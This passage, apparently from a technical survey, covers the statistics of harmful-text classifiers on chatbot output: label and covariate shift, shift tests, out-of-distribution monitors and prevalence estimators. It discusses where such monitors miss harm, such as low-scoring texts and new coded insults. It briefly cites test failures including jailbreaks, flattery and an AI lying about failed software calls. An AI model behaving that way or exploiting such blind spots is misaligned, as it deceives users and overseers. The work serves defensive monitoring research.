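Label shift changes the prevalence odds but not the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a harmful text is to get a given score than a harmless one. Suppose scores were calibrated at 50% prevalence, and prevalence then falls to 1%. A score of 0.9 still has a likelihood ratio of 9, but the prevalence odds have fallen from 1/1 to 1/99, so a text with that score now has only an 8.3% chance of being harmful. A text would need a score of 0.99 to have an even chance. The scores are now badly calibrated, but the guard still catches the same share of harmful texts.

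The reverse can happen too. For example, a guard might give only two scores, 0.1 and 0.9, and flag the texts that get 0.9. Of 10,000 human comments, 5,000 get each score, and the guard is perfectly calibrated on them. Of 10,000 machine texts, 8,000 get 0.1 and 2,000 get 0.9. The deployer's estimate of the error rates on machine text depends on what they assume has stayed the same as in the human comments.

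| | Human text | Machine text, same calibration curve | Machine text, same class-conditional distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts | 5,000 | 2,600 | 1,250 |
| Harmful texts passed | 500 | 800 | 125 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 500 | 200 | 875 |
| FNR | 10% | 31% | 10% |
| FPR | 10% | 2.7% | 10% |
| Precision | 90% | 90% | 56% |

If the calibration curve stays the same, the FNR triples even though the guard remains perfectly calibrated. One in ten of the texts that score 0.1 is harmful, and there are now many more of these texts, so they make up a larger share of all harmful texts. If the class-conditional distributions stay the same, the error rates don't change, but precision drops to 56%. Both machine-text columns fit the observed scores exactly.

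### Why covariate shift doesn't fix the calibration curve

Covariate shift and a stable calibration curve are different assumptions. Under covariate shift, each text is as likely to be harmful as before. Wu and Resnick show that the share of harmful texts at each score can still change, because quite different texts can get the same score and the mix of those texts can change.

Suppose two kinds of text score 0.7: misspelled insults, of which 90% are harmful, and blunt remarks about an identity group, of which 10% are harmful. If the insults make up three quarters of the human comments at that score, 70% of those comments are harmful, and the guard is calibrated there. If the insults make up a quarter of the machine texts at that score, the harmful share drops to 30%, even though the share within each kind is unchanged.

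Something like this happened in Welbl and colleagues' detoxification experiments, where texts containing the word "gay" came to make up a much larger share of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.5. Welbl and colleagues also point out a cruder cause. The standard test cut each continuation off after 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). This sometimes split a word, which rarely happens at the end of a human comment, and the classifier could treat the remaining fragment as a swear word.

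If label shift holds for the texts, it also holds for their scores. Covariate shift generally doesn't carry over in this way, which is why Tasche calls it "fragile". Tasche proves that covariate shift is certain to carry over only if the score keeps all the information in the text that bears on its label. Every text scoring 0.7, for example, would need to have the same probability of being harmful, which is a strict requirement for a real guard.

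Reducing each score to flagged or passed loses even more information. Precision can change while the calibration curve stays stable, because most flagged human comments might score close to 1 while most flagged machine texts score just above the threshold.

### What the wrong assumption can cost

Wu and Resnick measured the resulting error in simulations where they knew the true share of positives (harmful texts, in a guard's case). They generated a base dataset and a target dataset of 20,000 items each, labelled up to 2,000 items from the base, and estimated the share of positives in the target. In half of the runs the class-conditional distributions stayed the same between the datasets, and in the other half the calibration curve did. They ran both conditions with a strong classifier, whose scores separated the classes well, and with a weak one.

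| What really stayed fixed | Classifier | True share | Estimate assuming fixed class-conditional distributions | Estimate assuming a fixed calibration curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional distributions | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Class-conditional distributions | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

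The right assumption gave accurate estimates even with the weak classifier. Under the wrong assumption, the same classifier gave estimates of 23.9% for a true share of 60% and 98.0% for a true share of 33.4%. The 95% confidence intervals, 22.6% to 25.7% and 91.8% to 100%, were both far from the true shares. Such intervals account only for sampling error, so a deployer could report a narrow interval around a badly wrong estimate.

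The two errors go in opposite directions because a borrowed calibration curve damps changes, while borrowed class-conditional distributions exaggerate them. An estimate from a calibration curve can never leave the curve's range. In the 23.9% case, the curve came from data with only 20% positives, so it turned most scores into low probabilities. In the 98.0% case, the true share of positives rose only from about 27% at the lowest scores to 38% at the highest, so positives and negatives had nearly the same scores. Scores in the target data had risen a lot, and the method could come close to matching them only by treating almost everything as positive.

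The strong classifier was off by only 7 and 3 points under the wrong assumption, and Wu and Resnick conclude that this robustness makes a better classifier worth having. Their conclusion is less reassuring for a deployer, who knows that the guard is strong on human text but not whether it is still strong on machine text.

They also applied both assumptions to real Perspective scores for comments about news stories on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube in each week of 2022. The labels came from 3,460 comments posted in August 2021, each rated by five people. The choice of assumption affected the estimates far more than sampling error did. Towards the end of the year, it determined whether Twitter or Reddit appeared more toxic.

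In May 2022 Perspective changed and began giving many comments much lower scores. Wu and Resnick fitted separate calibration curves to the old and new versions. The estimates that assumed a stable curve barely moved that month, while those that assumed stable class-conditional distributions dropped sharply. Actual toxicity is unlikely to have fallen on all three platforms just as the classifier changed, so Wu and Resnick take this as one reason to prefer assuming a stable curve. They also suggest comparing the estimates from two independent classifiers. The May result is reasonable evidence for people's comments on those platforms, but it doesn't carry over to a chatbot.

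### Two worlds with the same scores

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that no method, however clever, can do without an assumption. Their argument compares two possible worlds, and the earlier example, in which the guard flags 274 of 10,000 chatbot outputs, shows how it works.

1. In the first world, 96 of the flagged texts and 4 of the passed texts are harmful, so the FNR is 4%.
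2. In the second world, the outputs are the same word for word, but another 100 of the passed texts are harmful. Perhaps they contain a coded insult that never came up in the old comments. The guard now misses 104 of 200 harmful texts, so the FNR is 52%.
3. The guard gives the same scores in both worlds, because it reads the same texts. The old labelled comments are also the same.
4. Any method that works from the old labels and the new texts therefore gets identical inputs in both worlds and returns the same estimate. It must be wrong in at least one of them.

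In general, if the target data and the assumptions together don't determine each text's probability of being harmful, there is at least one classifier whose accuracy can't be worked out from them. This is true even for a deployer who has unlimited machine text and can read all of it, not just the scores.

Even knowing the guard's accuracy would not be enough to determine its FNR. In a third world, 50 more of the passed texts and 50 more of the flagged texts are harmful than in the first. The guard then makes 54 misses and 128 false alarms, the same total of 182 errors as in the first world. Its accuracy is 98.2% in both worlds, but its FNR is 4% in the first and 27% in the third.

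Garg and colleagues show that the same problem arises in a case that may seem less contrived, where the deployer knows that the shift is either label shift or covariate shift, but not which. The two possibilities can fit exactly the same data and still imply different error rates for every classifier, so a method that is right in one case is wrong in the other. They also propose a method based on the classifier's confidence, which did well on many benchmarks, but accept that it too must fail on some shifts.

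Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a similar result for the class-conditional score distributions, which determine the FNR and FPR. They study classifiers that return a set of plausible labels, and ask where to set each class's threshold so that the set rarely omits the true label. Unless the shift is restricted, even unlimited unlabelled data can't determine useful thresholds. Returning every label always includes the true one, but is as useless as a guard that flags everything to reach zero FNR. Han and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case result, which doesn't rule out guarantees under label shift, covariate shift or another stated link between old and new data.

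Estimating prevalence perfectly is no easier than predicting accuracy perfectly. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proves that a perfect method for any one of three tasks (recalibrating a classifier on new data, estimating prevalence and predicting accuracy) would also solve the other two. A perfect prevalence estimator would give the error rates if applied separately to the flagged and the passed texts. In the first world it would find 96 harmful texts among the 274 flagged and 4 among the 9,726 passed, which is enough to calculate both the FNR and the FPR.

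The overall prevalence of harmful text isn't enough to determine a guard's error rates, since 100 harmful texts could be split between flagged and passed in any proportion. But it sometimes sets a limit on them. If a deployer had good reason to think that 5% of the outputs were harmful, a guard that flagged only 2.74% of all outputs would have to miss at least 45% of the harmful ones.

### Which assumption suits machine text

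Label shift requires machine text to score like human text of the same class, whether harmful or harmless. Zhang and Ren's paraphrasing experiment directly tests this because it kept prevalence fixed. The FNR rose from 4% to 30%, so the scores of harmful texts had clearly changed. The FPR hardly moved, which suggests that the assumption roughly held for harmless texts, at least at that threshold.

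Other comparisons find larger differences in style. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), comments from a model with no assigned persona averaged 79 words, against 34 for people's comments, and were more positive and less toxic. Both prevalence and style had therefore changed, which violates the label-shift assumption. Giving the model a persona reduced the average to about 36 words, but its comments were still more positive and less toxic than people's. *Machines in the Crowd* (2025) found that machine-generated comments on Reddit were longer and more repetitive than human ones and expressed less conflict.

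These averages mix harmful and harmless texts, so part of the difference could come from prevalence alone. *So let's replace this phrase with insult* (2025) looked only at toxic text. The human-written examples contained 390 different insults, more than any of the models produced. One model, Qwen3-32B, used a single swear word more than 15,000 times, over twice the count of the most common term in the human data. A guard trained on comments may well catch such repetitive text more easily, so a failure of the label-shift assumption doesn't always mean more misses. The narrower vocabulary could help explain why most detectors in Shen and colleagues' study did better on hate speech that models wrote on request.

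Covariate shift, in the form that Garg and colleagues use, has a different weakness because it requires every kind of target text to occur in the source data as well. A 400-word answer to a medical question has no counterpart among news comments, so the labels on those comments don't show how likely it is to be harmful. Many methods also assume a stable calibration curve. There is reason to doubt that assumption, because fewer of the texts that Perspective scored highly were toxic after Welbl and colleagues filtered their model.

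Both assumptions also depend on people labelling a text the same way whoever wrote it. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022) question this in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, in a case study of Perspective. Readers may accept a reclaimed slur from a member of the group it refers to, but a language model can't be a member. Moderators also weigh a commenter's freedom of speech against the harm to readers, and a model has no claim to free speech. Rauh and colleagues therefore expect different norms for machine text than for human text, though they note that nobody has firmly established the norms for machine text.

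Context can change a label too. Rauh and colleagues give the example "They should all be killed", which sounds toxic alone but not after a sentence about software experiments with a bug. Perspective's raters judged comments without the surrounding conversation, so the same words may need a different label if a deployer judges a chatbot's reply together with the prompt.

Experiments on how people react to machine authorship give mixed results. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025), 59 people interpreted replies that didn't fit the situation. Those who believed an AI had written the replies attributed the mismatch to a misunderstanding 455 times, compared with 177 times for those who believed a person had, and they saw irony less often. In the first study of *The AI Double Standard* (2024), immoral behaviour damaged people's attitudes towards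 an AI agent more than towards a human one. But *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that telling people a statement about gender came from AI did not significantly change how much they agreed with it. None of these experiments measured toxicity ratings, so the size of any concept shift in a guard's labels remains uncertain.

Some concept shift is the deployer's own choice. In Shen and colleagues' study, more than half of GPT-4's harmless texts contained swearing, and Perspective flagged many of GPT-4's harmless texts. A company that doesn't want its chatbot to swear would count some of those flags as correct, which would lower the FPR without any change in the guard or the text. The company would know it had changed its policy, but it wouldn't know if its readers had become stricter about what a machine may say, because the guard would give every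 text the same score as before.

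## Testing whether scores or texts have changed

An operator with a batch of old human comments and a batch of new machine texts can use a two-sample test to check whether the two differ by more than chance. The test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both batches came from the same distribution. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of a change. The operator can test the guard's outputs or the texts themselves, and each choice misses some changes that the other detects.

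### Comparing flag rates

Black-box shift detection, which Lipton and colleagues introduced, runs the same classifier on both batches and compares its outputs. The simplest output to compare is the flag rate, which depends on the prevalence $\pi$ and both error rates:

$$\text{flag rate} = \text{FPR} + \pi\,(1 - \text{FNR} - \text{FPR})$$

Under label shift, the guard's error rates stay fixed, so its flag rate changes exactly when the prevalence of harmful texts does, provided it flags harmful and harmless texts at different rates. Lipton and colleagues prove the general result for any number of classes. They designed their test to detect changes in prevalence, not in error rates. Without the label-shift assumption, a real difference in flag rates still shows that the texts have changed, provided the guard hasn't. Equal flag rates don't show that the texts are unchanged, because very different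 texts can produce the same outputs.

Pearson's chi-squared test is one way to compare the counts. It adds up the squared gaps between each observed count $O$ and the count $E$ that one would expect if both batches had the same flag rate:

$$X^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

In the running example, the guard flagged 274 of 10,000 texts when its FNR was 4% and 258 of 10,000 when its FNR was 20%. If the flag rate had not changed, the expected count would be 266 in each batch. This gives $X^2 = 0.49$ (p = 0.48), below the 3.84 required for significance at the 0.05 level. With the same prevalence and false alarms, the second count would have to fall to 230 to reach significance, which corresponds to an FNR of 48%.

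How far a change in error rates moves the number of flags depends on prevalence, as Zhang and Ren's self-harm detector shows. About half of their Reddit posts were harmful, and paraphrasing cut the number of flags from about 1,928 to 1,414 out of 4,000, a drop that any test would detect. In their production logs, only 89 of 20,000 texts were harmful. The same change in error rates would move that count from about 438 to 435, because 20 extra false alarms would nearly offset 23 extra misses.

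### Comparing whole score distributions

Flag rates ignore everything that happens on either side of the threshold. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses all the scores. For each score $s$, one calculates the share of texts at or below it in the source batch, $F_{\text{source}}(s)$, and in the target batch, $F_{\text{target}}(s)$. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

$$D = \max_s \left| F_{\text{source}}(s) - F_{\text{target}}(s) \right|$$

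Suppose each batch has 1,000 texts, and the largest gap is at a score of 0.2.

| Score at or below | Human texts | Machine texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 70% | 62% | 8 points |
| 0.4 | 82% | 79% | 3 points |
| 0.6 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 96% | 96% | 0 |

With batches of this size, a gap must be at least about 6.1 points to be significant at the 0.05 level. The observed gap is larger, with a p-value of about 0.003, so the test detects a change. But an operator who flags texts scoring above 0.8 would see no change in the flag rate, which is 4% in both batches.

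The KS test can also be weaker than the flag-rate test. If 1% of texts are harmful and the guard suddenly scores all of them near zero, the two cumulative curves move apart by only about one percentage point. Even with 10,000 texts per batch, significance requires a gap of 1.9 points, so the KS test could easily miss that the guard no longer catches any harmful texts. The flag-rate test would almost certainly detect the change, because flags would fall from 274 to about 178.

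Some guards return several scores, for example for insults, threats and sexual content. If an operator tests six independent scores at the 0.05 level, there is a 26% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, deal with this through the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With six scores, at least one p-value must then fall below 0.0083. The correction is conservative, but it works even when the scores are correlated, as a guard's scores usually are. (Repeating a test on every new batch in a stream causes similar false alarms.)

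### Comparing the texts themselves

A test on texts usually starts by turning each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that similar texts get similar lists. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then compares the two sets of embeddings through a kernel, a function that measures how similar two texts are. Rabanser and colleagues use one that equals 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared MMD compares similarity within batches with similarity across them:

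$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k}_{\text{source, source}} + \overline{k}_{\text{target, target}} - 2\,\overline{k}_{\text{source, target}}$$

Each $\overline{k}$ is an average over pairs of different texts. If the average similarity is 0.60 within the human batch, 0.70 within the machine batch and 0.55 between the two, the squared MMD is 0.20. To get a p-value, one pools the texts, splits them at random many times, and computes the fraction of splits that give a value at least that large.

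One could also run a KS test on each number in the embedding and apply the Bonferroni correction. This takes less compute, but *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that it misses changes that affect only the correlations between those numbers. With a suitable kernel, MMD detects any difference between the distributions if the batches are large enough. The compute it needs grows with the square of the batch size, and Rabanser and colleagues ran it on no more than 1,000 target samples.

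The operator can also train a source-or-target classifier on half of each batch and measure its accuracy on the other halves. If the batches are the same size and don't differ, accuracy should be near 50%. On 1,000 held-out texts, about 53% is already statistically significant, so a significant result can reflect a very small difference.

These tests can report a change when there is none. *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023) includes an experiment in which MMD gave a p-value of 0.00 for texts without drift. In *ASK-NN*, Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) proposed a test that counts how often a source text's nearest neighbour is also a source text. Their formula for its p-value was unreliable on real text embeddings, but random reshuffling brought false alarms back to about the intended rate. Operators can easily check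 for false alarms by first running their chosen test on two random halves of the old human comments.

### Which tests detect which changes

Rabanser and colleagues compared these methods on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. They simulated shifts in several ways, such as adding noise, rotating images, making adversarial changes and removing part of one class. They varied the strength of the shift and the share of images affected, and repeated each experiment on five random splits. The table shows the share of these shifts that each method detected, by the number of target images.

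| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the classifier's probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Chi-squared test on its predicted classes | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Source-or-target classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |

The classifier's own probabilities were the best representation overall, and much better than its final decisions. This favours testing a guard's scores rather than its flags. But the image classifiers returned ten probabilities, one for each class, while many guards return only one score, which gives the test less information.

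The averages also combine very different detection rates for different types of shift. With the classifier's probabilities and 1,000 images, the KS tests detected 97% of the strongest rotations, translations and zooms, but only 40% of the changes in prevalence, where part of one class was missing. Detection averaged 54% when an alteration affected only a tenth of the images, and harmful text is usually much rarer than one in ten.

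In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the study and got detection rates within 3 to 5 percentage points of the originals on average. They reran the tests on pixels and random combinations of pixels, but not the tests on classifier outputs, which had done best in the original study.

Pullu and colleagues then added artificial changes to a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. At their default thresholds, two KS tests and standard MMD raised alarms on at least 98% of the stretches of data to which they had added no changes. A faster version of MMD, with a threshold set on unchanged data, raised alarms on 3.2% of such stretches and detected 80.4% of those with strong changes. They used some of the unchanged data both to set the threshold and to measure false alarms. No method reliably detected the weak changes, which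 altered fewer than 0.6% of the labels.

In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) compared tests on a classifier's outputs with tests on its inputs. Tests on outputs were best at detecting changes in how common a disease was, but much worse at detecting changes in the images. When the mix of mammography scanners changed, a test on outputs detected 25% of the shifts with 250 exams, while MMD on image features detected at least 80% with every trained encoder. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of test. Like a new scanner, machine authorship changes how the input looks, possibly without changing the correct label.

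### Why tests on texts nearly always fire

If a guard was trained on human comments, a test on texts mostly detects that a machine wrote the new ones, which the operator already knows. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to separate human from machine text on four benchmarks. Its AUROC, the probability that a random machine text gets a higher score than a random human one, was between 0.976 and 1.000. A source-or-target classifier does the same task, so a test based on it would reach significance with very few texts.

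Human and machine texts differ even within the same genre. Zakharov and colleagues compared abstracts written by people with abstracts written by GPT-4, and most tests detected the difference at moderate batch sizes. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (Zeng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports average distances between embeddings of 0.30 among machine texts, 0.47 among human texts and 1.60 between the two groups. On a second dataset, whose texts had been altered to evade detection, the distance between the groups was 0.79, less than the 0.87 among human texts. The size of the gap depends on the texts and probably also on the encoder, but few chatbots are set up to evade detection. In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026), posts from fine-tuned models came closest to human posts on X, but consistent linguistic differences remained.

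An off-the-shelf detector of machine text would be a poor substitute for a classifier trained on the operator's own batches. A detector that Shen, Wang and colleagues trained on peer reviews had an AUROC of only 0.533 on a benchmark of mixed genres, barely better than guessing. Operators have examples of both kinds of text to train on, so they don't need a detector that generalises. In practice, their batches will also differ in topic and length, which makes them even easier to tell apart.

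The alarm also doesn't show whether the guard has become better or worse. Paraphrasing made the self-harm detector miss far more, whereas bullet points made several guards slightly more accurate. A sensitive test on the texts would probably raise the alarm in both cases. In one example of a harmless shift, Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and evaluated it on photographs taken from the other. The shift tests detected the change, but the classifier was as accurate as before.

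To find out whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest having someone label the examples that the source-or-target classifier most confidently assigns to the target. In their experiments, one label per 100 to 1,000 samples was enough for a good estimate of accuracy. This is less promising when harm is rare, because the texts that look most machine-written may all be harmless, and the FNR can't be estimated without harmful texts. They are also the texts least like the guard's training data, so even an FPR measured on them may not apply to the rest.

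Another approach is to specify which changes the test should ignore. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, developed a version of MMD that raises an alarm only for differences that a chosen "context" doesn't explain. If the context is the classifier's prediction, the test compares texts that received similar predictions, so a change in how often each prediction occurs doesn't by itself cause an alarm. But human and machine texts with the same score still differ in style, which can trigger the test. An operator can't solve this by making authorship the context, because the method needs every context in the new data to occur in the old data, and the old comments contain no machine text.

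Tests on texts are more useful when both batches are machine-written, because the difference between human and machine writing no longer hides other changes. An operator who compares last month's chatbot outputs with this month's can detect a new generator or a new kind of request. But the operator usually has no labelled machine text to go with the earlier batch, so the classifier's error rate before the change is unknown.

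### When tests on scores mislead

A test on scores doesn't detect differences in style that don't affect the guard, so its alarms are more likely to matter than those from a test on texts. Machine authorship can still shift scores. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), language models imitated individual social media users, and Perspective usually scored the models' replies as more toxic than the imitated user's typical tweet. The scores alone don't show whether the replies were more toxic or Perspective overestimated their toxicity.

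Tests on scores also raise an alarm when only prevalence changes. If the share of harmful outputs in the running example rises from 1% to 3% and both error rates stay the same, the number of flags rises from 274 to about 463. The operator may well want to know about the extra harm, but the guard has not become less accurate. A fall in prevalence, which one would expect from a well-filtered chatbot, causes the same kind of alarm. Roschewitz and colleagues try to remove this effect by resampling the old data to match an estimate of the new prevalence before comparing again. But their estimate relies on the label-shift assumption, so it can be wrong when the inputs have changed too.

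Changes in prevalence and FNR can also cancel out in the flag rate. Suppose prevalence rises from 1% to 1.2% while the FNR rises from 4% to 20%. Out of 10,000 texts, the guard then catches 96 of 120 harmful ones and still flags about 178 harmless ones, for a total of about 274, the same as before. Misses have risen from 4 to 24, but a test on flag rates finds no change.

A KS test on the full range of scores might detect that case, but it would miss a change in which texts with a new coded insult replace harmless texts that had the same scores. A test on the texts could in principle detect the new wording, but the machine style would already have triggered its alarm, which would look the same with or without the insult.

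Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a shift can leave a classifier's outputs unchanged, but think this may be very unlikely unless somebody causes it deliberately. This is less reassuring for guards than for the image classifiers they studied, because the selection effect can leave the remaining harm in a filtered chatbot's output among low-scoring texts without anybody intending it. A test on scores is least likely to find the harm there.

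### Flagging unfamiliar texts one by one

The difference between old and new texts can also help a guard judge a single text. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) combines guards with out-of-distribution detectors, which score how much a text differs from the training data. The combined system can flag a text for looking harmful, for looking unfamiliar, or for a combination of the two.

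Existing guards have seen so many kinds of harm that it is hard to find a new one to test them on. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guards on a restricted set of conversations and tested them on seven kinds of failure that they had left out, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lying about failed software calls. They tried several detectors, two of which worked well:

- Perplexity measures how surprising a language model trained on safe conversations finds the text.
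- Mahalanobis distance measures how far the guard's internal activations for a text lie from those for safe training conversations, allowing for how much those normally vary.

They added a multiple of the detector's score to the guard's score, choosing the largest multiple that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of harm. They set the threshold for each combined score so that it flagged 1% of familiar, safe conversations.

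| Method | Average recall on new failures | Recall on jailbreaks | False positives on harmless Swahili text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| Guard and perplexity | 43.1% | 61.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 64.7% | 98.4% |
| Guard and both detectors | 45.7% | 70.0% | 97.8% |

With both detectors, the average false negative rate fell from about 61% to 54%. In a separate comparison across model sizes, the best combination with a small guard did at least as well as a guard about 20 times larger without a detector. The gains were uneven, with recall on insecure code rising only from 0.0% to 0.6% and recall on hidden software calls falling from 2.8% to 2.2%. Perplexity did poorly when only a few words in a long conversation were unusual, because it averages over the whole text. Mahalanobis distance requires access to the guard's internals, so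 users of a hosted service such as Perspective can't calculate it.

The Swahili column shows the same difficulty that affects tests on whole batches. The conversations were machine translations of safe English ones, but Mahalanobis distance led the combined monitor to flag almost all of them because they were unfamiliar. A guard trained on human comments could raise similar false alarms on machine text. After Feng and colleagues added only 20 harmless Swahili examples to the detector's training data, false positives fell to 7.6% and average recall stayed at 44.8%. But they measured that recall on the original seven kinds of failure, not on harmful Swahili text, so it is unclear whether a detector that has learned to accept a new style would still catch harm written in it.

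## Estimating the new share of harmful text under label shift

A shift test can show that the flag rate has changed, but not how much of the new text is harmful. If label shift holds, a deployer can calculate this share from the new flag rate and the guard's old FNR and FPR. But label shift implies that the FNR and FPR haven't changed, so anyone who uses these methods is assuming that the guard works as well on machine text as it did on human text.

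### From the flag rate to prevalence

The flag rate $r$ depends, as before, on the prevalence $\pi$ and both error rates:

$$r = \pi\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$$

The deployer can count $r$ on the machine text and knows both error rates from the old labels, which leaves one unknown:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{1 - \text{FNR} - \text{FPR}}$$

In the running example, the guard flags 274 of 10,000 outputs, with an FNR of 4% and an FPR of 1.8%. The estimated share of harmful text is (2.74 − 1.8) / 94.2, or 1.0%, which matches the true share. The raw flag rate of 2.74% is nearly three times as high because most of the flags are false alarms.

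Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave a correction. The formula above is often called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Lipton and colleagues independently developed a version for machine learning, though epidemiologists had been using the idea since 1966.

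When harmful text is rare, the estimate depends heavily on the exact FPR. If the deployer measured the 1.8% on 2,000 harmless comments, the true FPR could plausibly lie between 1.3% and 2.5%. An FPR of 1.3% would give an estimated prevalence of 1.5%, and an FPR of 2.5% would give 0.3%. The deployer can narrow this range by labelling more harmless comments, but not by collecting more machine text. The Bristol Vaccine Centre, which publishes software for the adjustment, warns that exact error rates are very hard to obtain in practice.

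The formula can also give impossible answers. The estimated prevalence is negative if the flag rate is below the FPR, and exceeds 100% if the flag rate is above 1 − FNR. According to the notes to Ausvet's online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, such results are inconsistent with the assumed error rates. A slightly negative estimate can still be due to chance when almost none of the text is harmful.

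Lipton and colleagues set negative values to zero before retraining a classifier. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, re-estimate the class shares for each new batch in a stream and keep the negative values so that the estimates are right on average. A deployer who averages weekly estimates should also keep them, because replacing them with zero would push the average up.

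### Several kinds of harm

Some guards sort texts into several classes, and they may confuse one kind of harm with another. Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), the method of Lipton and colleagues, handles this with a confusion matrix, which gives the share of each class that receives each verdict. Here is an example for a guard with three classes:

| True class | Verdict: harmless | Verdict: insult | Verdict: threat |
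|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Insult | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Threat | 10% | 30% | 60% |

If 90% of the machine texts are harmless, 8% are insults and 2% are threats, the guard's verdicts will be 87.4% harmless, 9.7% insult and 2.9% threat. The deployer sees only the verdicts and has to work backwards. Each verdict gives one equation, and in matrix form the solution is

$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{C}\,\boldsymbol{\pi} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat{\boldsymbol{\pi}} = \mathbf{C}^{-1}\,\mathbf{r}$$

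where $\mathbf{r}$ lists the shares of the verdicts, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ lists the shares of the true classes, and each column of $\mathbf{C}$ holds the verdict rates for one true class. With two classes this is the Rogan–Gladen estimator again. Lipton and colleagues mostly work with weights, $w$, which are each class's new share divided by its old one. A weight of 2 for threats means that they have become twice as common.

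BBSE needs three conditions:

- Label shift holds.
- Every class in the new data also occurs in the labelled data.
- The confusion matrix is invertible, so that different mixes of classes always lead to different verdicts.

With two classes, the matrix is invertible if the guard flags harmful and harmless texts at different rates. The guard doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated. But if the two rates are close, small errors in the flag rate cause large errors in the estimated prevalence. On the chatbot prompts that Lin and colleagues collected, HateBERT flagged 77% of the toxic prompts and about 88% of the harmless ones (calculated from its precision). At those rates, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate would shift the estimated prevalence by about nine points.

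Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimates converge on the true shares as both datasets grow. They also bound the error for $n$ labelled source texts, $m$ unlabelled target texts and $k$ classes. With high probability,

$$\lVert\hat{w}-w\rVert^2 \le \frac{a}{\sigma_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2\log n}{n}+\frac{k\log m}{m}\right)$$

where $a$ is a constant. The number $\sigma_{\min}$ measures how far the confusion matrix is from being impossible to invert, after weighting each class by its share of the old data. More machine text shrinks only the second term in the brackets. The first depends on the number of old labels, and it grows with the size of the shift.

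Even for a perfect guard, $\sigma_{\min}$ is only the share of the rarer class in the labelled data. The bound applies once $n$ exceeds $80\log(n)/\sigma_{\min}^2$. A perfect guard therefore needs about 2,500 labelled comments if half of them are harmful, and about 13 million if 1% are. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the formula can be useful with far fewer labels. The bound still supports Lipton and colleagues' advice to build a labelled set with equal numbers from each class, if one can choose what to label.

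BBSE can also use scores instead of verdicts. With two classes, the deployer needs only the guard's average score on old harmful texts, on old harmless texts and on the new texts:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{\text{average}_{\text{new}} - \text{average}_{\text{harmless}}}{\text{average}_{\text{harmful}} - \text{average}_{\text{harmless}}}$$

If the classifier's scores averaged 0.80 on old harmful comments and 0.10 on old harmless ones, and they average 0.17 on the machine texts, the estimated harmful share is (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 10%. This version uses no threshold, and in the experiments described below it was usually more accurate than the version based on verdicts.

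### The likelihood method

An average still loses information, because very different sets of scores can have the same average. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, proposed a method that uses each score separately. It starts with the old prevalence, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, as its first guess $\pi$ and then repeats two steps:

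1. Correct every score $s_i$ for the current guess:

$$s_i' = \frac{\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,s_i}{\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,s_i+\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi_{\text{old}}}\,(1-s_i)}$$

2. Use the average of the corrected scores as the next guess.

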